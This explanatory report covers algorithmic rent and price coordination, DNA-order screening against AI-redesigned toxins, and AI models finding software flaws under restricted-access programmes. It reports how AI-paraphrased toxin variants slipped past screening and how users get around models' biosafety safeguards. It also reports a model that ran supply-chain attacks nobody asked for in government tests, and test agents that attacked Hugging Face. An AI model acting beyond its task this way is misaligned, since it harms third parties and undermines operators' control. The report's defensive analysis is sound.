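The most important legal case concerns a different mechanism. It involves RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy, which RealPage used to recommend rents to all of them. It also alleges that rules known as guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings RealPage hosted.

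Calvano and colleagues' programs coordinated without any link between them. RealPage's customers all relied on one program that could draw on their competitors' confidential data, so the program was a shared cause within a single industry. Coordination was also easier to prove in RealPage's case, because a common supplier leaves behind contracts, marketing material and minutes of meetings.

ProPublica, a news organisation, published an investigation of RealPage in 2022, and renters began suing within months. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025, which a federal judge approved in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. Under its terms:

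- RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions.
- It may train its models on nonpublic data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Its present models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state.
- Limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and each landlord must set them individually.
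- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued. The companies denied wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had broken the law.

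It is unclear whether such a sum will deter others. *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers that algorithmic coordination cost renters an average of $70 a month. At that rate, $360 million would repay about 430,000 households for one year of overcharges, but the settlements cover seven years of rent, so a company might conclude that the practice was worth it.

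The litigation changed how a widely used product works, but the change came more than three years after journalists exposed the problem, and the remedy covers a single company. Competing landlords may continue to use the same program, and nobody has yet shown that the litigation has lowered rents.

### New pricing laws

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires proof of an agreement. Firms that merely charge similar prices don't break it, even if they all benefit. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that prosecutors can treat a software supplier as the hub of a conspiracy and its customers as the spokes, but that this argument often fails when the customers never dealt with one another.

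According to Morgan, legislators in 24 states introduced 51 bills on algorithmic pricing in early 2025, compared with 10 in all of 2024. New York was the first state to ban coordinated rent-setting through software, and Connecticut has since passed a similar ban.

California's law applies to every industry, so it carries over much better than a rule about rents. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. Since January 2026, the law has banned using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and has also banned coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends.

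New Jersey's law covers only housing, but its rules there are broader. It applies to systems that use several landlords' confidential data. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*, it also applies when many landlords take advice from the same or a very similar algorithm in a way that helps them raise rents in parallel. The law could therefore cover a shared program that uses no confidential data. It takes effect in July 2027.

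Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that these laws are vague and differ from state to state, so companies can't tell what is legal. They have a point about California, where the courts will have to define "coerces" because the statute doesn't. A cautious firm may give up useful software to avoid a lawsuit, and a landlord who prices badly without it may leave apartments empty.

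These laws would probably also miss the case that Calvano and colleagues studied. Two sellers who each train their own program on public prices have no common algorithm, no confidential data and no agreement. To cover these sellers, a law would have to forbid an outcome, and a court would then have to decide what the competitive price should have been.

### Why testing each algorithm alone would miss the harm

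Suppose a regulator requires every seller to submit its pricing program for testing. An inspector first checks whether the program pursues the goal its owner gave it. It maximises profit as intended, so in this respect it is perfectly aligned. The inspector then runs it against a standard opponent. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, programs facing an unfamiliar opponent charged prices only 13% of the way to the monopoly level, so most would have passed. The same programs charged far more when they faced the program they had trained with. Inspecting each program separately would miss this, because the higher prices depend on how the two have adapted to each other.

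A useful test would have to run the actual competing programs together. Calvano and colleagues suggested that competition authorities could demand firms' algorithms and run them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. This might protect innocent firms as well as expose guilty ones. The authorities would need a reason to investigate the market, a good model of its customers, and the programs in their current state, including everything they have learned in the market.

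Monitoring market outcomes can supply that reason. The German study was possible because petrol prices there are public, and its method doesn't require access to the pricing programs. A competition authority could use the same method elsewhere by recording when sellers adopt pricing software and comparing margins in markets with and without competitors. Morgan suggests that investigators should also look for industries in which an intermediary collects prices from competing firms. Neither approach requires determining whether the programs truly punish each other.

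Monitoring can give false alarms, because prices also rise when costs do. It is also slow, and the German study of software from 2017 did not appear in its final form until 2024. An authority that collected the data routinely could act sooner. If it required firms to report when they start using pricing software, it would not have to infer this from breaks in the price record.

### Changing the algorithms

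Engineers could also try to build programs that don't drift towards high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Asker and colleagues with short-sighted pricing programs. After each period, a program learned from what it had earned at the price it charged and from estimates of what it would have earned at every other price. Prices fell to the competitive level because the programs learned that a price cut would have earned more.

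Other changes could backfire. Preventing programs from seeing their competitors' prices would stop them from punishing price cuts, but it might not lower prices. In another experiment that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, and the high prices survived even when they re-paired the programs. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from programs that had no means of punishing anyone. Forcing firms to retrain their programs periodically would break up established pairs, but Calvano and colleagues' re-paired programs soon learned to coordinate again.

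Sellers would also have to adopt a better design, but they have little reason to install a program that lowers prices for the whole market, so its supplier would struggle to sell it. In most safety work the developer usually wants the product to be safe, but here the benefit would go to customers, who don't choose the pricing programs. A law or the marketplace operator would therefore have to require the design, since either could bind all sellers at once, as in Google DeepMind's plan for markets of AI agents.

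## Screening DNA orders against AI-designed proteins

An AI system can design a harmful protein, but someone still has to make it, and that usually begins with an order for custom DNA. Several hundred companies around the world sell such DNA. Many of them check each order before filling it, which gives them a chance to intercept a harmful design. They can do this without knowing which AI system, if any, produced the design.

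### What protein-design models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does, such as digesting food, fighting an infection or poisoning a cell. A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies which amino acids a cell joins and in what order. To make a new protein, a laboratory can therefore buy DNA with the right sequence and put it into living cells, which build the protein.

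*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the several kinds of AI tool that help with protein design carry different risks. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, which mostly helps people understand existing biology. Generative models produce new sequences. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes RFdiffusion, which turns random noise into the backbone of a protein that meets the user's requirements. Another model designed a fluorescent protein called esmGFP, which glowed when researchers made it even though its sequence was very different from those of natural proteins.

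The newest tools design whole sets of genes. In August 2026, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute published the AI-designed genomes of 16 working viruses, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments.

All these tools fit Drexler's description of AI services because each returns a design and stops. The danger comes from what a user might do with the design.

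### Why DNA suppliers check orders

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a virus's published sequence could be enough to recreate it. In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Suppliers had reputations to protect, and in 2009 several founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, but following it was voluntary.

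In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how his company and others screen orders. They first look for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other hazards. If they find one, they investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match does not automatically lead to a refusal, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

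The software compares the ordered sequence with a large database. If the closest match is a known sequence of concern, it flags the order, and otherwise it can clear it. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that this method mostly defines danger by the organism a sequence comes from, so it flags harmless genes that come from a regulated organism and clears harmful sequences that don't resemble any known sequence of concern. False alarms take up suppliers' staff time and delay legitimate research, so suppliers can't make the software flag everything that looks slightly suspicious.

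### The test with AI-redesigned toxins

People can use protein-design tools to change much of a toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Screening software may then miss the toxin, just as software that looks for copied text may miss an essay in which a student has reworded every sentence. Researchers at Microsoft called this kind of redesign "paraphrasing" and tested whether screening software would detect it.

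According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker began with a pilot for a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to produce alternative versions of ricin, a plant poison, and sent the sequences to four DNA suppliers. Virtually all of the sequences passed the screening. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council who read their paper at the workshop warned them that they probably didn't want to distribute it.

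The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. The team used open-source design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then worked with four commercial suppliers to test whether existing screening tools would flag them. Thousands of variants went undetected. The researchers and the screening providers then updated the screening databases and software. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

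*The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's summary of the work, applies that percentage to variants that were more likely to keep the original protein's function. It makes sense to concentrate on these, because missing a variant that no longer works does no harm. But about 30 of every 1,000 variants in the dangerous group would still have passed.

The researchers ran the test entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of those 30 would be toxic. Perhaps none would, because changing a protein's sequence often stops it from working. And some variants that the software rated unlikely to work might work after all, and the 97% does not cover them. Somebody would have to make the proteins to find out, and it is hard to justify producing new toxins to test a screening program.

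The study also tested only software. It didn't measure how often a supplier's staff would have turned the customer away or how many suppliers installed the updates. Staff refusals would make the system safer than the figures indicate, while uninstalled updates could make it less safe. Zakaria and colleagues cite a later stress test in which even updated tools differed in performance.

In the pilot, four suppliers missed nearly all the variants, probably because their screening tools relied on similar comparisons. A customer whose order none of them would refuse had nothing to gain by choosing carefully among them. The shared weakness also made repair easier, because a few developers could fix the software for many suppliers. They released their updates before the paper appeared.

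### Whether chatbots help beginners in the laboratory

Protein-design models are mainly useful to people who already know biology. Language models raise a different concern because they could coach people who don't. They look capable of this on written tests. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, reports that AI systems have surpassed PhD-level experts on some relevant benchmarks (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). However, answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out.

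*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

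The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

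Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of the people with language models and 18.8% of the others to succeed. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the work was hard for beginners, but weak evidence that language models didn't help.

Other results suggest that the language models helped a little. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks, and estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

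Both groups considered YouTube more useful than any single language model. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching somebody do it than by reading instructions. The models were also often wrong, recommending incorrect sequences and reagents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave bad advice.

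That problem may shrink as models improve. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models. But the researchers used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so an ordinary user in 2025 would probably have received less help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

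The trial's organisers provided a working laboratory and the necessary DNA, but a real attacker would have to obtain both. If language models make the laboratory work easy for beginners, screening will become more valuable, because the DNA order will be one of the few remaining points where somebody can stop an attacker. If the work stays difficult, screening will still protect against the smaller number of people who have the skills.

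### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with US federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains that certified suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

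| Place | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers they buy from | In full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Nobody yet, but a proposed law would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

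The US policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, privately funded work makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but a supplier with only privately funded customers doesn't have that reason to screen. NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining two bipartisan bills.

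A policy from the White House is also easy to reverse. A 2024 framework had already tied federal funding to screening, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The EU's proposal would be harder to undo. Mehta and Hopkins report that it allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

Coverage elsewhere is patchy. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had screening that an outsider could identify. This figure probably understates coverage, because the suppliers that screen tend to be large and others may screen without saying so. China has no national screening rule, although it has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. BGI and some other large Chinese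 companies have joined the consortium voluntarily.

National rules can affect suppliers in other countries. US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to follow US rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But their estimate is for a law that covers the whole US market, so the November policy will affect fewer orders.

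### The case for a checkpoint

*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* identifies three places for a safeguard: the design software, the protein sequence it produces, and the DNA order. Developers can train their software to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't affect other developers' software and may not control their own once they have published it. Wittmann and colleagues produced their variants with open-source tools, which anyone can copy and modify. Bengio and colleagues add that users can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological abilities.

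A DNA supplier's check applies equally to a design from a specialised model, a chatbot's suggestion and a sequence copied from a journal. It would remain useful even if AI progress stopped, because the smallpox sale in 2006 involved no AI. It also doesn't depend on knowing an AI system's goals, which alignment researchers still can't establish reliably.

Screening has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make it compulsory. The signatories called it one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures. It would restrict AI companies very little, since DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, but many suppliers want a law too. Gammack complains that a company that skips screening can win orders from one that does it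 properly, and a law would remove that advantage. Large suppliers might also gain, because smaller competitors would find the paperwork harder to afford.

### Where the checkpoint can fail

An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check properly, so average performance can be misleading. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Better pattern-matching alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the virus is well known and the suppliers also needed to ask who was buying.

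Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes to achieve by 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. This would offer little protection against someone who knew which suppliers were in the other 28%, so Sentinel Bio wants enough secrecy about each supplier's practices that an attacker can't tell. Someone choosing at random would then have a 72% chance of being caught on the first attempt, which may be enough to deter many people. However, secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers and governments to see which suppliers screen poorly.

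Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. But the policy applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer a trade-in.

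The hardest long-term problem is screening for proteins that do harm in new ways. Wittmann and colleagues' updates recognise altered versions of known proteins, but a new kind of harmful protein would have no original to resemble. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. Researchers are trying to build tools that estimate what a sequence does instead of where it comes from. Those tools would need data on what makes proteins harmful, which biosecurity researchers are reluctant to collect in one place. For now, inventing a new toxin is probably much harder than modifying a known one, so the existing checks cover the easier method.

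### What extra money could improve

Screening does well on timing, one of the tests for comparing safety work, because suppliers already have the software and developers can update it within months. Its carry-over is limited because it covers every AI tool that leads to a DNA order but doesn't help with AI risks in pricing or computer security. Even within biology, it misses anyone who works with existing organisms instead of ordering DNA.

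Some parts of this work are more neglected than others. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 US federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The heads of the largest AI companies are also asking for a law, so one more campaigner may not change much. Routine upkeep attracts less attention. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software, but these duties depend on funding it may not receive. Small suppliers in poorer countries often lack the staff to run a screening system, and Zakaria and colleagues recommend giving them cheap tools and simple checklists before expecting them to detect AI-designed proteins. A modest grant could make a large difference to such a supplier, particularly if an attacker would otherwise have ordered from it.

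Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. These cost far more than screening software, but they would also help against natural diseases and against an attacker whose DNA order got through.

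## Using AI to find and patch software flaws

Software has no checkpoint comparable to a DNA supplier, which can stop a dangerous order by refusing it. When someone discovers a flaw in a popular program, millions of computers may already be running it. They stay exposed until the program's developers write a fix, called a patch, and users install it.

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, the first step in patching them, but attackers need to find flaws too. Defence-first development here therefore means influencing who gets to use the models first, and for what.

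### Finding, fixing and installing

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to update, which they need because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

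Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and its maintainers get an AI tool that finds 100 a month, six months before attackers get it. If the maintainers can patch 100 flaws a month, they remove 600 before the attackers start, leaving 400. If they can patch only 10 a month, they remove 60, leaving 940. A tool that found flaws twice as fast wouldn't help the slower team, but adding a second team of the same size would double the number of patches.

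Even the faster team protects only the users who install its patches. Users who haven't updated after six months still have all 1,000 flaws in their software, and attackers can now study 600 patches.

The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If only 50 of the 600 are serious, and the maintainers can tell which, the slower team could patch those in five months. Sorting the flaws by severity may therefore protect users more than finding additional ones.

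### How well AI systems attack a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete them all, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems.

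| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

The difference between three and six successes out of ten attempts may be partly luck. Average progress gives a steadier comparison. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16.

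A real attack would be harder than AISI's test, in which the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results don't show that these models could break into a well-defended company. However, the models made more progress when AISI let them process more text, and they were still improving at the limit it set, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

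AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the time horizon would grow eightfold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the later one.

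Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster one. It can no longer find out from its tests, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The February estimate seems more reliable, because leaving out any single model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the work of METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks more broadly.

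An organisation that takes half a year to install updates may still be patching the flaws found by one model when attackers get a much better one, because the doubling time is under five months.

### Where the figure of over 1,000% comes from

One claim from 2026 is that new AI models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The claim most likely originated with Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* charts 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The monthly counts listed by software developer Simon Willison average 21.5 for 2025, so April's total was about 1,870% higher.

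Another possible source is Anthropic's statement that several organisations with early access to Mythos Preview were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. A tenfold rate is a 900% increase, so "more than ten times" could mean an increase of over 1,000%. But Anthropic didn't name those organisations or publish their earlier rates, so outsiders can check only the Firefox figure.

The Firefox figure counts fixes, so it doesn't mean that the browser became more dangerous. Two of the flaws were 15 and 20 years old. Of the 423 flaws, Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release and roughly 37 that it fixed in other releases. The rest came from other AI models, outside researchers and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash.

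Mozilla also changed more than the model. Its engineers had built a system in which many copies of a model search different files at once, and each must produce a working test that demonstrates the flaw. The test requirement removes most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI tools impractical. Mozilla was already finding many flaws with this system and Claude Opus 4.6 before it got Mythos Preview, and its monthly fixes had reached 76 by March. Fixes rose about 460% from March to April, and even some of that rise may be due to the engineers' growing experience.

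Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. An attacker usually has to combine such a flaw with others to take over somebody's computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process that isolates it from the rest of the system.

### Giving defenders the first turn

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. In April 2026 it set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

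Within a month, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

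Such a head start lasts only until another developer catches up. By May, GPT-5.5 was completing AISI's simulated attack as often as Mythos Preview had in April. One company's restrictions therefore gain little time unless its competitors restrict their models too.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but limited what most customers could do with it. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified it as OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI began the rollout two days later with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reports that OpenAI would reserve the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the restrictions through a programme called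 Daybreak.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, which gives some idea of what these limits prevent. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. Filters may block such an attack, but removing the model's tendency to attempt one is an alignment problem.

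Restrictions also hinder defenders, who need to test whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. The company must therefore tell genuine security testers from attackers posing as them, much as a DNA supplier must screen its customers.

### Reports arrive faster than patches

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain a large part of this software, and much of the internet depends on it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, records the figures for 22 May.

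| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

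Some of this gap is normal, because maintainers had received many of the reports only recently and Anthropic may not notice a patch released without an announcement. Its May update reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover flaws maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the ones that were taking longest.

Some reports may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. The firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates, so there is also a queue before reports reach maintainers.

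Anthropic acknowledges that the low number of patches also reflects a real problem. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. They were already handling many poor AI-generated reports, which take seconds to write but may take hours to disprove. Even if companies find flaws faster, a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings still can't hire help to fix them.

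In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low patch rate so odd that he suspected something was wrong with the data. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, including ones in Linux, OpenSSL and other widely used software. For each of the rest, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that will later let anyone check that the company hasn't altered the record. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished flaws are.

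Paid staff who repair their own code can work much faster. Anthropic sells companies a tool that searches their code and proposes fixes, and in the three weeks after its launch, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to change the code. AI can draft a patch for a volunteer too, but someone who knows the program still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

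### When operators can't install a patch

A patch has no effect until the people who run the software install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in WolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which could have made a fake bank site look real. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device's manufacturer still has to put the new version into its product and get it to customers. Some old devices will probably never receive it.

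Operators of factories and hospitals may have to stop a machine to update it, and a faulty update could do more immediate harm than the flaw. They can still protect themselves without the patch. Anthropic recommends measures such as secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. AISI gives similar advice. These precautions are older than the AI models and work against flaws nobody has found yet.

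Firefox provides some evidence for this kind of work. Security researchers had previously escaped its sandbox by tampering with shared templates, called prototypes, in the browser's more privileged process. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nothing could alter them, instead of repairing each flaw separately. When its engineers later read the records of their AI searches, they saw that the frozen prototypes had stopped many attempts at the same kind of escape.

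### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Mozilla's experience made its engineers optimistic. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). A program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who can find nearly all of them could leave attackers with very few to exploit. Developers can also find and fix flaws in new code before releasing it, so users don't have to install patches for them. Mozilla intends to search every change to Firefox this way.

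The argument that AI favors attackers is about the period before software becomes much safer. An attacker needs only enough flaws to get in, while a defender has to deal with all of them on every computer. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but warns of new risks at the present stage, when models find flaws faster than people patch them. It also expects many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

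The two views are compatible because defenders differ widely in their ability and incentive to fix flaws. Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates directly to users. More than 100 people contributed code to its effort. An organisation like this can probably gain more from AI than its attackers do. The maker of a cheap internet-connected camera has less reason to keep updating it after the sale, so an attacker who learns about a flaw may be able to exploit it for years.

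It is less certain that defenders will ever run out of flaws to find. Programmers keep adding code, and a better model may find subtle mistakes that Mythos Preview missed. Mozilla says it hasn't found them all yet. A drop in its monthly fixes would be good evidence for Holley's view if its models and searches kept improving, but not if the drop came from tired engineers or less searching.

The published figures also count flaws and patches rather than break-ins prevented. Many of the flaws might have stayed hidden for another 20 years if nobody had built these models. In that case, patching them is partly a fix for a danger that AI developers created, and counting every patch as a net gain in safety would be a mistake.

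### How much protection came from the developers' decisions

Nobody has measured how much of the protection comes from the companies that control general models and how much comes from the people who secure particular software, but Firefox allows a rough comparison. Mythos Preview found about 73% of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, so most of the fixes depended on Anthropic's decision to share the model early. But Mozilla's engineers had to check and fix every flaw. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone when it gave Mozilla access, attackers could have searched for those flaws while the engineers were still fixing them.

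In open-source software, the head start achieved much less. Anthropic's restraint protected all the projects equally in April, since attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview against any of them. Seven months later, about 88% of the reported flaws still had no known patch. The unpatched projects' continued protection depends largely on nobody else finding the same flaws.

In the first few months, Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to restrict access probably mattered more than anything maintainers could have done, because no plausible number of volunteers could have patched thousands of flaws in the week a model came out. But that protection ends when a developer drops its restrictions or a competitor releases an equally capable model, perhaps one that anyone can download and modify. Restricting customers also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, such as the one in July when OpenAI's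 test agents attacked Hugging Face. A patch works against every model and every human attacker once it is installed.

Restricting a model and funding maintainers therefore make each other more valuable. A six-month delay is far more useful if maintainers have the resources to fix flaws during it, and a developer that restricts a model without funding repairs wastes much of that time. Anthropic has begun to support maintainers through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps them sort and process bug reports. A donor would probably do more good by paying for this work, or for the patches themselves, than by paying for another search for flaws.

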